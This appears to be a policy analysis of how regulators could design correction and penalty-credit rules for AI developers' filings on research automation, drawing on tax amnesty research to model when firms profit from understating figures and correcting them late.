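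Relative to revenue, GE's fine was about a tenth of Facebook's. This may be partly because GE's wrong statement lasted three weeks and Facebook's more than two years, and the Commission has to consider how long an infringement lasts. But Facebook also committed two infringements and GE only one, so comparing the fines doesn't show how much a quick correction lowers a fine.

### Four ways to handle a wrong report

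| | US tax | US emissions | US company accounts | EU mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or option to correct | Option, if the company wants the credit | Duty | Duty if the error is material | Duty |
| Deadline | None before the cut-off | 45 days from discovery, with extensions | Four business days for the warning, from the company's conclusion | Without delay |
| Cut-off event | First contact with the taxpayer, or certain contacts with others | None: the duty continues after the EPA's notice | No fixed event | No fixed event |
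| Treatment of intent | No credit for fraud | Duty applies regardless of intent | Duty applies regardless, but fraud brings heavier charges | Negligence is enough for a fine |
| Penalty credit | Full waiver of the 20% penalty | None in the reporting rule | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Public visibility | Confidential | The EPA publishes most emissions data | Public, though revisions and adjustments are easy to miss | Filing confidential, fine public |

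The tax authority can waive the penalty on a corrected return because the correction comes with a payment. A taxpayer that amends its return pays back everything it gained from the error, so apart from the delay, the government is no worse off than if the first return had been right. Emissions reports and merger forms give officials information they need by a certain time, and interest can't make up for a decision already made on the wrong figure. Officials also need filings on research automation in time to act on them, so the tax waiver wouldn't suit those filings without a deadline.

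## Could penalty credit lead developers to understate first and correct later?

A US taxpayer can leave a wrong return uncorrected for years and escape the penalty by filing an amended return before the tax authority contacts them about it. The same rule for AI developers would allow strategic late correction, in which a developer understates a figure on purpose, or leaves a known error in place, and corrects it only when detection becomes likely.

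### When waiting pays

Comparing a correction with permanent silence treats the decision as one that a developer makes once. In practice the developer faces it again every quarter. Let *g* be its gain from leaving the low figure in place for another quarter, *h* the chance that the regulator finds the error in that quarter, and *F* the penalty if it does. Correcting now costs *s(t)*, and correcting next quarter costs *s(t+1)*. A developer that waits collects *g*, pays *F* if it is caught, and otherwise corrects a quarter later. Waiting therefore pays if

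$$g > hF + (1-h)\,s(t+1) - s(t)$$

The right-hand side is the cost of waiting. Suppose the low figure is worth $2 million a quarter because it postpones security measures, the penalty is $20 million, and the law waives all of it until an inquiry starts. Both *s* terms are then zero. At a 5% chance of detection, waiting has an expected cost of $1 million and gains $2 million, so the developer waits, and waits again next quarter if the chance is unchanged. If the chance rises to 15%, the expected cost is $3 million, so the developer corrects while the waiver still applies. The cost and gain are equal at 10%. If the fine were capped at $1 million, as it is for a first violation in California, the developer would wait even if it were certain to be caught.

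German tax law has offered almost exactly these terms. Taxpayers who disclosed hidden income before an investigation began paid ten years of back taxes with 6% annual interest, and no fine. In February 2010 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia bought data on German-owned Swiss accounts from an informant for €2.5 million, and the press covered the purchase widely. The terms of disclosure had not changed, but the risk of staying silent had gone up. Germans made 28,329 disclosures that year, about 18,100 more than the average for the previous four years (Langenmayr 2015, *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*).

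Roughly 10,000 people a year had come forward before the purchase, so the waiver also reached some who had no special reason to expect a visit. But some evaders ignore a rising risk. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) studies who used a tax amnesty before and after governments began sharing bank data. The sharing seems to have improved compliance mainly among the less wealthy. A few moderately wealthy participants disclosed hidden real estate, which the exchange doesn't cover, but nobody in the top 10% did. Evaders with the best hiding places may have felt the new risk least, and a developer whose error is in poorly kept logs might be in a similar position.

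### How a free exit changes the first filing

The waiver also affects whether a developer files a false figure in the first place. Suppose the regulator opens an inquiry into the developer in 15% of quarters, and an inquiry always finds the error. Without penalty credit, understating gains the developer $2 million a quarter but costs it an average of $3 million in penalties, so it isn't worth doing.

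Suppose the waiver is available and the developer hears of two out of three inquiries before they start, perhaps because a former employee mentions an interview or the regulator has just questioned a rival. In those cases it corrects its report in time and pays no penalty. It pays only when an inquiry takes it by surprise, which happens in 5% of quarters. The expected cost falls to $1 million, which makes the understatement profitable.

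Langenmayr built this mechanism into a model of offshore tax evasion. People decide whether to hide income before they know whether the risk of detection will be high or low, which depends, for example, on whether an informant sells their bank's records. They differ in how much evasion troubles their conscience. The least scrupulous evade and never confess, and the most scrupulous never evade. Those in between evade, then confess if the risk turns out to be high. Some of them would not have evaded if they could not confess later. In the extreme case, where confessing brings no fine and takes no effort, people evade as if the low risk were certain.

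Other economists reached the same result for crime in general. In *Self-Reporting and Ex Post Asymmetric Information* (Feess and Heesen, 2002), offenders learn something about their own risk of being caught after the offence. Self-reporting then works like a financial option, and the crime rate rises unless the authority steps up its efforts. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* (Feess and Walzl, 2006), the best reduction in the fine gets smaller as offenders' risks vary more, at least when those risks are evenly distributed. On that reasoning, an AI regulator should offer less credit if some developers can tell they are safe while others can tell they are about to be caught.

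The tax models still understate the problem for AI developers in one respect. Andreoni (1991), in *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, points out that an amnesty everyone expects would change nothing in a world without surprises, because a taxpayer who knew he would confess later would have to pay back everything he had gained and might as well report honestly from the start. A developer, however, keeps the $2 million for each quarter that the low figure stood, because a correction can't undo the months it went without the security measures. It can therefore plan a late correction from the beginning.

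A developer could profit from understating first and correcting later if it knew when an audit was coming. Suppose a law combined an open waiver with an annual outside audit like the one Illinois will require. The developer could file low figures for three quarters and correct them shortly before the auditor arrived. With a 5% chance of detection in each of those quarters, it would gain about $2.9 million on average.

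### Do tax amnesties lead to more evasion?

Tax amnesties give temporary relief from penalties to people who pay what they owe. *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991) models a case where some taxpayers discover after filing that evasion bothers them more than they expected, and an amnesty lets them correct their returns. But the more likely people think an amnesty is, the less income they report in the first place. A government has to weigh this lost revenue against what the amnesty brings in.

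Langenmayr tested the idea on the offshore disclosure programme that the US tax authority opened in March 2009, its first broad offer of lower civil penalties to deliberate evaders since 1952. Participants still paid the tax, interest, a penalty on the tax and a further 20% of the value of their foreign accounts. The median penalty was about $108,000, against a median of about $16,000 in tax and interest. Evaders who stayed silent and were caught risked losing half their account balance and going to prison. About 15,000 people came forward before the programme closed in October.

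Nobody can observe hidden income directly, so Langenmayr used the deposits that US residents held in offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey. The comparison group was a weighted mix of countries whose deposits had moved like those of the US before 2009, with Canada making up 77% and Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden the rest. After the programme opened, US deposits fell by less than those of the comparison group, leaving more US money offshore than expected from the comparison. The gaps were generally smaller when Langenmayr repeated the exercise for countries without a new programme. The US gap widened after the programme closed, which Langenmayr attributes partly to people expecting another chance.

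The direction of this result fits the theory, but the test covers only one country during a financial crisis. The euro crisis may have reduced deposits from the European comparison countries in 2010, which would exaggerate the gap, so the 2009 gap is better evidence than the larger one that followed. Offshore deposits also include lawful money and companies' money.

*An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (Shevlin, Thornock and Williams, 2016) compared listed companies based in US states that held a tax amnesty with similar companies elsewhere. After a state's first amnesty, the share of income that its companies paid in state taxes fell by between 0.44 and 0.99 percentage points, or 8% to 18% of the average rate. In a test that separated the rounds, the drop was 0.64 points after the first amnesty and 1.25 points after the third and later ones. The average amnesty led to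 an estimated $28 million in lost tax from small listed companies over the following years, while a typical amnesty recovered about $100 million.

Lower tax rates can also reflect lawful planning, and states tend to hold amnesties when their budgets are in trouble, so the amnesty may not explain the whole drop. Large companies hardly responded, perhaps because tax officials already watch them closely. Frontier AI developers are large too, but they would behave like those companies only if the regulator examined them often.

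Both of those studies concern people who evade more because they might be forgiven one day. Ross and Buckwalter (2013), in *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, looked for taxpayers who delay on purpose because they know an amnesty is coming, which is closer to the case of the developer that knows its audit date. Legislatures usually debate an amnesty for months before it opens, so a firm that needs cash can stop handing over the sales tax it collects, use the money as a free loan, and pay during the amnesty. Accountants often advise clients who discover they owe tax in another state to look for an amnesty before reporting themselves. When Arkansas asked participants in its 1997 amnesty why they had not paid, 44% of the answers described intentional reasons.

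Ross and Buckwalter studied 106 state tax amnesties, 81 of which excluded recent debts. If taxpayers delay payment on purpose, revenue in the months before an amnesty should hold up better in states with such an exclusion, and it did. They put the deliberately delayed payments at 4.3% to 6.4% of what an average amnesty recovered, and higher with another statistical method.

That conversion looks wrong. Read in the usual way, their estimates mean that total tax revenue grew three to five percentage points faster where amnesties excluded recent debts, while an average amnesty brought in only 0.7% of a state's tax revenue. Taxpayers can't have held back several times as much as they later paid, so the estimates probably also reflect other differences between the states. They support the view that some taxpayers delay on purpose, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many do.

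*Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with the Dominican Republic's tax authority, which sent different messages about an amnesty to randomly chosen groups among some 125,000 tax debtors. The messages persuaded more people to join, and the groups that received them paid no less income tax over the next two years, though the estimates are imprecise. Debtors who received no message could also join, so the experiment measured the effect of drawing in extra participants, not the effect of holding an amnesty.

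### Credit that shrinks

A regulator could discourage delay by reducing the credit as time passes. Suppose correcting is free this quarter and costs $2 million next quarter. A developer that waits has a 5% chance of detection, which adds $1 million in expected penalties, and a 95% chance of having to pay the $2 million. Its total expected cost is $2.9 million, more than the $2 million it would gain by waiting, so it corrects now.

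The price of correcting a report has to keep rising the longer a developer waits. If it stayed at $2 million, a developer that had missed the first deadline would wait another quarter, because doing so would cost only $900,000. To prevent that, correcting in the following quarter would have to cost about $3.2 million.

This calculation applies to a developer that expects to correct next quarter, for instance because an audit is due. A developer that plans to correct only if it hears of an inquiry will usually never face the higher penalty for correcting late, so that penalty hardly affects its decision. At a steady 5% risk, it gains an average of $1 million a quarter by staying silent, however quickly the credit shrinks. Only a higher chance of detection or a higher overall penalty changes that. Raising the penalty for companies that knowingly stay silent, as the US export-control agency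 does, therefore helps. In this example, the penalty would have to double to $40 million for silence to stop being profitable.

The US offshore programme followed this pattern. The penalty on foreign accounts rose from 20% of their value in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012, and the tax authority had warned in 2009 that later terms might be worse. Even so, about 18,000 people did not come forward until 2011. Some may not have heard of the first programme, but many probably did not intend to confess until they thought their risk had risen.

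Large companies seem to respond when they believe the terms will not improve. One message in the Dominican experiment told debtors that the government would not offer such discounts again. It raised participation by about one percentage point among all taxpayers, from 18%, but by about five points among larger employers, from 35% in one size group and 45% in the largest. The country had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012, so debtors had some reason to doubt the promise. The message did not measurably raise the average amount taxpayers paid.

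*Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (Kapon, 2022) offers an argument for credit that grows over time instead of shrinking. In its model, the best amnesty becomes more generous until it reaches a limit, and then the cycle starts again. People who gain little from their crimes always report, while those who gain a lot wait until the end of the cycle. Shrinking credit is least attractive to a developer that has gained a great deal from an old understatement, and a regulator may most want that developer's correction. But if developers expected generous terms to return, they would wait for them, as companies in states with repeated amnesties appeared to learn to do.

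### Taking back the gain

Benefit recapture deals with delay more directly. If the developer must pay back $2 million for every quarter the low figure goes uncorrected, waiting one more quarter at a 5% risk costs $2.9 million. That is the same as with the shrinking credit, but the charge now depends on the developer's actual gain. As long as the penalty for being caught is larger than the total the developer would have to pay back, planning to correct a quarter later is never profitable.

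But the regulator must be able to measure the gain. If it can prove only half the gain, or $1 million a quarter, waiting costs the developer $1.95 million, less than it gains, so it waits. Since a developer's gain from a low figure is hard to prove, a legislature could instead set a fixed charge per quarter, though the charge would be too low for some developers and too high for others.

Recapture also doesn't remove the temptation to understate. Tax disclosure programmes normally include recapture, yet Langenmayr's model still predicts that they increase evasion. People who confess or are caught give up the gain, but the rest keep it.

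### Ending the credit before the warning

A developer that waits for an inquiry before correcting can escape the penalty only if it hears of the inquiry while credit is still available. A regulator could prevent this by ending credit earlier, for example on the day officials decide to open an inquiry, before anyone outside the agency knows. The developer's warnings would then come too late. It would again face the full 15% risk, and understating would cost more than it gained.

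The table compares the remedies for a developer deciding whether to understate. The low figure is worth $2 million a quarter to the developer, and nobody examines it after four quarters. There is a 15% chance of an inquiry each quarter, and the developer learns of two out of three inquiries in time to act. A developer caught by an inquiry pays $20 million in total.

| Terms for correcting | Developer's average result from understating |
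|---|---|
| No credit | Loses $3.2 million |
| Full waiver until an inquiry starts | Gains $3.2 million |
| Waiver that costs $2 million more each quarter, starting at zero | Gains $2.4 million |
| Full waiver of the penalty, but all gains handed back | Gains $1.7 million |
| Full waiver that ends before any warning | Loses $3.2 million |

Recapture and shrinking credit make a later correction more expensive, but in this example the developer usually doesn't need to make one, so it still gains by understating. Only the early cut-off restores the deterrent that the waiver removed. The cut-off works only if the regulator can keep its decisions secret, and with five or six frontier developers in the industry, news of an official's questions may spread quickly.

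An early cut-off also hurts companies that never planned to understate, such as a developer that discovers a forgotten cluster the day after officials open a file. Ross and Buckwalter see the same drawback in excluding recent debts from a tax amnesty, because the exclusion also keeps out taxpayers who happened to fall behind shortly before the amnesty and would gladly have paid.

A regulator could soften this by reducing the credit at the cut-off instead of ending it. In *Optimal Self-Reporting Schemes with Multiple Stages and Option Values* (Feess and Walzl, 2005), an offender can confess before an investigation or between detection and conviction. Lower fines at either stage lead to more offences, but Feess and Walzl still conclude that the authority should offer them at both.

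### What is a late correction worth?

The argument for accepting late corrections is that the regulator may otherwise get none. In Langenmayr's model, a well-designed disclosure programme increases both tax evasion and revenue after costs. The extra revenue comes entirely from lower administrative costs, because evaders can assemble their own records more easily than officials can.

To check whether those savings are real, Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices and received 18 answers from 12 of the 16 states. About 60% said a disclosure greatly reduced their work, while about 16% said it added work, mainly because officials had to check the facts. Offices estimated that a disclosed case took six and a half days on average, which implies about 56 days for a case officials had to work out themselves. An AI regulator would save much less because it would have only a handful of developers to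 examine.

Feess and Heesen show that self-reporting can leave society better off even if the authority has to keep the crime rate from rising. This suggests that the authority can use some of what it saves to increase the risk for those who stay silent.

Andreoni's argument depends on how many people were already cheating. An amnesty tempts some honest people to cheat, but it also recovers money from people who would have cheated anyway. In a worked example, the amnesty leads everybody to cheat, yet revenue still rises if more than half of taxpayers were already cheating. Andreoni also values amnesties as insurance against bad luck, but that benefit hardly matters for companies with billions in revenue. A regulator of AI developers would need to know how many would understate without any credit. With only five or six companies, one company's conduct could change the answer, and nobody knows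 in advance how each will behave.

With or without penalty credit, developers can also avoid filing a correction by leaving the 30% on file and reporting 48% in the next quarter as if automation had grown. They risk the penalty if someone checks the old logs, but they avoid drawing attention to the error. If late corrections earned no credit, more developers would probably do this.

Corrections also lose value quickly because research automation changes fast. If Anthropic had understated Claude's share of its research in a filing for February 2026 and corrected it in August, officials would have learned almost nothing about what its agents were doing in August, because the company's own estimate of that share had risen from less than 1% to 26%.

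If a figure of 48% would have triggered stronger security for a new model, the correction is most useful before the developer finishes training the model and starts using it across its research. After that, the model has already gone without that security. If officials only want to know what the agents are doing now, an accurate filing for the next quarter is more useful to them than a corrected old one. So the correction of a one-off mistake, such as a forgotten cluster, loses most of its value once the next accurate figure arrives or the decision has passed, whichever comes first. With quarterly filings, that takes at most about three months.

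An error in the method lasts longer because it makes every later filing wrong in the same way. If managers told staff to use too narrow a definition of an autonomous job, for example, a correction after two years would still fix the current figure as well as the old ones. Such an understatement may be deliberate, and the developer has profited from it every quarter. The regulator would therefore be especially reluctant to reward a late correction of this kind, even though it would learn the most from it.

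## What would a correction rule for research-automation reports have to say?

A regulator that wants to penalize a developer less for forgetting to count a cluster than for deliberately choosing a narrow definition needs a rule that distinguishes the two. Nobody has published a complete rule of this kind. ARI's blueprint includes a sentence protecting good-faith corrections, and a few other proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover other parts. Any test, deadline or sample rule below without a named source is an illustration, not a published proposal.

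### Why 30% might become a higher number

If a developer reports 30% automation and later reports a higher figure, it may have misread its records, changed how it counts, obtained better evidence, or let its agents do more of the work. Penalty credit makes sense only if the first figure was wrong when the developer filed it.

One test is to redo the old calculation as the developer should have done it on the filing date. Let *M₀* be the method in force that day, and *R₀* the records the developer held then, whether or not anyone had looked at them. The developer should have reported *M₀(R₀)*. Let *M₁* be a later method, and *R₁* later evidence about the same quarter.

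| What happened | Test | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Filed figure differs from *M₀(R₀)* | An analyst forgot a cluster | Correction, with a possible penalty |
| New method | *M₁(R₀)* differs from *M₀(R₀)* | The developer starts counting jobs that agents took over midway | Restated figure, no penalty |
| Better evidence | *M₀(R₁)* differs from *M₀(R₀)* | Staff find more defects in code that AI wrote last quarter | Revised figure, no penalty |
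| New facts | The figures cover different quarters | Agents did 30% in the first quarter and 48% in the second | Update, no penalty |

For some metrics, better evidence routinely arrives after the first report. If developers count defects in AI-written work, as Chan and colleagues propose, the first quarter's count will keep rising as people find more of that quarter's defects, even though nobody made a mistake in the original report.

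A developer can also change its method and fix an error at the same time. Suppose it filed 30%, the old method properly applied gives 36%, and the new method gives 48%. Six points of the increase correct the error, and twelve come from the new method. If the developer reports only the 48% and mentions its new method, it hides the error. A rule could prevent this by requiring developers to report, with every changed figure, the result of correctly applying the old method to the old records.

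The test needs a fixed *M₀*. If the regulator has defined "autonomous", that definition is the method, and managers who told staff to count more narrowly were wrong from the first filing. If it hasn't, the only baseline is the method the developer wrote down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests that auditors register their questions and metrics before they know the results. Developers could likewise file their method before the quarter ends, so that they could not later describe a mistake as a choice of method. Under the FRONTIER bill before the US House of Representatives, a large developer would similarly have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its safety framework.

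Current bills don't make these distinctions. The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Rep. Moran introduced in June, would require developers to report certain events to the Commerce Department within seven days. Reportable events include evidence that a model has, without prompting, shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for national security or public safety. The bill comes closer than the others to a federal reporting duty on research automation, though it covers a model's capability and not the share of research work that AI does. Developers would have to send supplemental reports as more material information became available, so a developer whose first report was wrong could present the correct facts as new information. That does little harm if officials only want to stay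 informed, but a law that reduces penalties for errors has to establish whether an error occurred.

### Does a new method reopen old quarters?

Definitions of research automation will change, because reasonable people already measure different things. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank IFP, suggests comparing the compute used for AI-designed experiments with the compute used for human-designed ones. On that measure, an experiment designed by a person and run by an agent counts as human work, but it could count as autonomous under a rule based on who ran it.

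Suppose a developer reports the agents' share as 30%, 33% and 36% for three quarters, then adopts a broader method and reports 50%. The regulator sees a jump of 14 points. If the new method would have given 48% for the third quarter, the agents' share grew by two points, and the change of method accounts for the other twelve.

Recalculating every old quarter would restore the trend. But the old logs may lack the labels the new method needs, and a developer that must rebuild years of records each time it improves its method has a reason not to improve it. Calculating only the current quarter both ways would take the least work. The developer would use fresh records to file 38% under the old method and 50% under the new one, and the regulator could see the twelve-point difference.

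One overlapping quarter is probably enough in most cases. The regulator should be able to ask for more if the new method suggests that the developer crossed a safety threshold earlier than previously thought. Even then, the developer would owe no penalty for a figure that was right under the method in force at the time.

### Which errors are large enough to matter?

The state laws' ban on false statements and ARI's proposed mid-quarter filings both depend on the word "material". Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) likewise recommends banning "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements in required disclosures. None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for "material", so each developer must decide whether a two-point difference qualifies.

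A simple cut-off in percentage points works badly near the ends of the scale. If a developer files 96% and the right figure is 98%, the error is only two points, but people direct half as much of the compute as the regulator believes. A drafter could compare the error with whichever share is smaller, the agents' or the humans'. With *f* as the filed percentage and *a* as the right one, an error would be material if

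$$\frac{|a - f|}{\min(a,\; 100 - a)} > 0.1$$

Reporting 30% when the correct figure is 48% gives 18/48, or 0.375, well over the one-tenth limit. Reporting 47% instead of 48% gives 1/48, or about 0.02. Reporting 96% instead of 98% gives 2/2, or 1. The limit is arbitrary, but a developer can apply it without a lawyer.

Some small errors should count regardless of the formula, as they do under the SEC's guidance on company accounts. These should include errors that hid a trend or a crossed threshold, or that led the developer to miss a material-change filing.

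A developer should have to report every error, and the materiality test should decide only how quickly. Material errors would need a prompt notice, and the developer could list the others in its next quarterly filing. If small errors went unreported, the regulator could not notice when they were all in the same direction.

### When does a company discover that an estimate was wrong?

An error in a record such as a compute log has a clear discovery date, when somebody notices that two numbers don't match, but an error in an estimate based on judgement, such as a staff survey, rarely does. For example, a researcher may suspect in May that a filed speed-up of 1.4 is too low and be only half convinced by July.

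The proposals count the deadline for reporting an incident from when a developer reasonably believes one has happened. The FRONTIER bill would give developers 72 hours after they learn facts sufficient to establish that belief, and the incident-reporting bill would give them seven days after they know or reasonably believe that something reportable has happened. Anthropic suggests 15 days. This starting point works for a stolen model but poorly for a contested estimate, because two well-informed employees can reasonably believe different things about the estimate on the same day.

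A drafter could look instead at which figure the company uses. Suppose a developer files 1.4 in April, and in June its safety committee uses 2.0 to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. From that day the company is relying on a different figure from the one it gave the government, and a dated document proves it. A board paper or investor presentation could also serve as proof.

Managers who know about this rule can keep the higher figure out of documents. To limit that, the rule could also require the officer who signs the filings to review past estimates once a year and confirm or change them. An error that the evidence already showed would then count as discovered no later than the review date.

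Sometimes the two sides will disagree about whether there was an error. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests judging audit quality partly by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A regulator could apply this idea by giving the records behind the 1.4 to two outside assessors. If they estimated 1.2 and 2.0, the developer's figure would be one defensible reading, but if they estimated 1.9 and 2.1, it would be hard to defend. Two assessors can overlook the same thing, and few people are qualified to do this work, so the regulator should treat their estimates as evidence but not as enough to settle the dispute.

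The incident clauses refer to what the developer knows or believes but don't specify which employees' knowledge counts. If only the signing officer's knowledge counts, staff have a reason to keep that officer uninformed. If any employee's knowledge counts, the deadline may start with a remark in a chat that nobody recognised as a report of an error.

A middle course is to start the deadline when someone preparing the filing learns of the error, or when anyone's message about it reaches a designated address, whether or not it has been opened. Anthropic would require developers to keep anonymous internal channels for compliance concerns, and messages to such a channel are dated. Under the incident-reporting bill, developers would already state when, or roughly when, they discovered what they are reporting. A correction form could include the same question, and an examiner could check the answer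 against the channel's log.

### Is correcting a duty, or a way to earn credit?

Penalty credit alone gives a developer no reason to correct a figure it reported honestly, since it owes no penalty to reduce. If the rule only imposes a duty to correct, a careless developer must give the government the evidence for a fine, so it may stay silent and risk being caught.

A rule can both require corrections and give credit for them. Missing the correction deadline would be a violation in itself, as it is under the 45-day emissions rule, and meeting it would cancel the penalty for the original error. The credit would apply to that error, which the government might never have found, so it would not simply reward companies for obeying the law. The statute would have to state that a required correction still earns credit, or officials could refuse it by arguing that the developer had no choice.

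A right to cure resembles credit for correction, but it can remove the incentive to correct a report before being caught. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency framework that would have given companies 30 days to cure violations before penalties took effect, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. If the 30 days began with a notice from the attorney general, as in several state privacy laws, a developer could leave an inaccurate figure of 30% on file until the notice arrived, then correct it and pay nothing. Its expected penalty would be zero however likely it was to be caught.

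A cure period suits a missing document better than an inaccurate report. If a developer forgot to publish its safety framework, publishing it fixes most of the problem, but a corrected figure can't undo decisions that officials already made using the wrong one. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the proposal, says enforcement should concentrate on "purposeful misconduct", and a penalty-free cure period fits that aim badly. The enforcement provisions in Anthropic's 2026 framework include no cure period, and penalties would rise with repeated violations and the developer's global revenue.

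*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closer to penalty credit in its glossary, which describes safe harbours that can reduce penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in some serious or bad-faith cases. But the paper's recommendation would protect outside researchers and auditors, not developers that file wrong figures. The paper also warns against giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits.

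### Which events should end full credit?

Full credit makes sense as long as the regulator would probably not have learned of the error without the developer's correction. Some warnings should therefore end eligibility for full credit, while others should only start the developer's deadline for correcting the report.

| Event | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator decides to open an inquiry | Ends full credit | Examiners would probably find the error |
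| An outside auditor questions the figure | Ends full credit | The auditor would probably report it |
| An employee tells the regulator | Reduces credit if the developer still meets its own deadline | The regulator knows, but the developer may not know that it does |
| An employee complains internally | Starts the deadline | Managers would discourage complaints that cost them credit |
| A journalist asks about the figure | Starts the deadline if the question contains specific evidence | A rumour or a rival's tip should not cancel credit |
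| A news outlet publishes the error | Ends full credit | The regulator can read it |

The auditor's first question is a better cut-off for correction credit than the auditor's report. Under the FRONTIER bill, a verifier would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not read them and then rush out a correction. But the developer would have heard the verifier's questions weeks earlier and could have issued a correction then.

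If a strict deadline runs from the discovery of an error, a legislature can leave credit available after a complaint or a journalist's call without rewarding most companies that waited for a warning. A developer that had known about the error for six months would have lost its credit long before the journalist called. This works only if examiners can prove what people knew.

### What should a knowing falsehood cost?

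Denying all credit for deliberate understatements is the simplest choice and has obvious moral appeal, but it gives a developer that has lied no financial reason to confess. The drafter has to weigh that against the risk that reducing the penalty for confessed lies makes lying more attractive.

ARI would penalise only knowing falsehoods in filings, so if liars could get no credit, its protection for corrections would have almost no penalties to reduce. A drafter starting from that blueprint has to either offer liars some credit or add a penalty for carelessness.

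The incident-reporting bill would let officials set the penalty, up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. They would weigh culpability, past violations and good-faith efforts to comply. A more predictable rule could reduce the penalty only for companies whose current managers uncovered the lie, with no reduction for the people who told it. This would give new managers a reason to check old records.

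A correction rule has to define a repeated error. Counting errors by cause is fairer than counting each wrong figure, because one mislabelled category of jobs can make six quarters of figures wrong. Once the developer has promised to fix that cause, correcting another error that results from it should earn less credit.

A run of upward corrections is a good reason to examine the developer's method, but not to fine it. If errors were as likely to be too high as too low, four corrections in a row would all be upward only one time in sixteen. Honest omissions make such a run more likely because they mostly lower the reported share, as forgetting some of the agents' hours always does.

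### Who sees the correction, and who can use it?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports form a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves inaccurate. That argument depends on the record surviving and on somebody discovering the inaccuracy, which is hard when the evidence is in the company's job logs. If a corrected filing replaces the old one, nobody can later see how often a developer changed its figures, so the regulator should keep both versions, with dates.

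The same paper suggests that developers could prepare public reports by redacting the confidential quarterly ones. A developer would then have to correct both versions, or the public one would still show 30% after the government's had been corrected to 48%.

Fist and colleagues think the public interest in company-level automation figures outweighs most commercial concerns. They want companies to publish the figures but don't recommend a legal mandate. Publishing corrections as well would give developers more reason not to come forward, and publishing only aggregates doesn't fully solve this. If five developers report and the government publishes their average, one developer's correction from 30% to 48% raises it by 3.6 points. Anyone who compares the old and new averages can work out that the figures rose by 18 points in total, and may guess which developer made the correction. The regulator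 could instead publish only the number of corrections each year and how many raised the reported figure.

Whether other authorities may use a report is a separate choice, and the two House bills take opposite approaches. The FRONTIER bill would give state attorneys general access to developers' filings. The incident-reporting bill would bar using a report as evidence in any civil, criminal or administrative proceeding against the developer that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Agencies that received the information from the Commerce Department would face the same limits.

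That shield has three exceptions. Officials could act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Anyone could establish liability with information obtained independently. That probably includes the job logs, since the bill protects only material created solely to prepare or submit a report. And the government could use a report to enforce the bill.

The last exception matters most for corrections. A state attorney general suing under another law could not use a corrected report, but Commerce could use it to show that the first report was false or late. A legislature that adopted this shield would therefore still need the agency that receives the filing to offer penalty credit. Together, the shield and the credit would cover much of the risk that keeps a company's lawyers from approving a correction. The shield would also deprive people with legitimate claims against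 the developer of a piece of evidence.

### Two rules and three cases

These two invented rules combine the choices. The penalty for an understatement is $20 million. A developer that loses full credit pays the whole $20 million under the strict rule and $10 million under the generous one.

| | Strict rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|
| A higher figure for an old quarter | A correction, unless the developer had filed its old method in advance | A correction only if the developer misread its records |
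| After a new method | Recalculate four earlier quarters | Leave old quarters alone |
| The deadline starts when | Any employee has reason to doubt the figure | The signing officer concludes that it is wrong |
| Time to correct | 21 days | 90 days |
| Full credit ends with | An internal complaint, a journalist's question or an inquiry | Formal notice of an inquiry |

An engineer finds that the job-sorting software counted 18 million of the agents' chip-hours as human work. Fourteen days later, the developer corrects its reported figure from 30% to 48%. It pays no penalty under either rule.

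The result would change if another employee had remarked in a chat, six weeks earlier, that the agents' hours looked low. Under the strict rule, the 21 days would already have run out, and the developer would owe $20 million for an honest mistake that it fixed within two weeks of understanding it. A company that foresaw this might not report the mistake. The generous rule avoids that injustice, but it would also have let the developer take 90 days to correct the report, so the regulator could have relied on the 30% figure for another quarter.

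Suppose the regulator hasn't defined "autonomous", and the developer got 30% by counting only jobs that an agent had started. Its new method also counts jobs that agents took over midway, and gives 40% for the same quarter. The first figure was right under the method in use at the time, so by the test above it isn't an error and needs no penalty credit.

The strict rule treats a change of method as a correction if the developer never filed its old method. Somebody on its staff probably doubted the old method months earlier, so the correction would count as late and cost the developer $20 million. Developers would learn to stick with their old methods, and the regulator would keep receiving low figures.

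Under the generous rule, the developer files 43% for the next quarter and leaves the earlier 30% unchanged. The regulator sees a rise of 13 points, ten of them from the change in method. The rule also lets the developer hide errors. If the old method, properly applied, would have given 34% instead of 30%, then four of the ten points were an error that the developer never has to mention.

A manager notices in May that the first-quarter filing should have given 48%, but the next three filings contain the same mislabelling. In February an employee complains through the internal channel, and a week later the developer corrects all four filings. The low figures were worth $2 million a quarter, or $6 million over the nine months after the manager noticed.

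The developer pays $20 million under the strict rule, because the deadline passed in May or June and the complaint ended full credit anyway. That is a fitting penalty for concealment, but the developer's lawyers know the amount when they read the complaint. Correcting the report costs $20 million for certain, while silence costs that much only if the employee or somebody else tells the regulator. Unless the lawyers think exposure is certain, they will expect the company to save money on average by saying nothing.

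Under the generous rule, the developer pays nothing and keeps the $6 million if the signing officer first learned of the error from the complaint. Other companies would conclude that a manager who knows of an error can leave it uncorrected as long as the officer doesn't find out.

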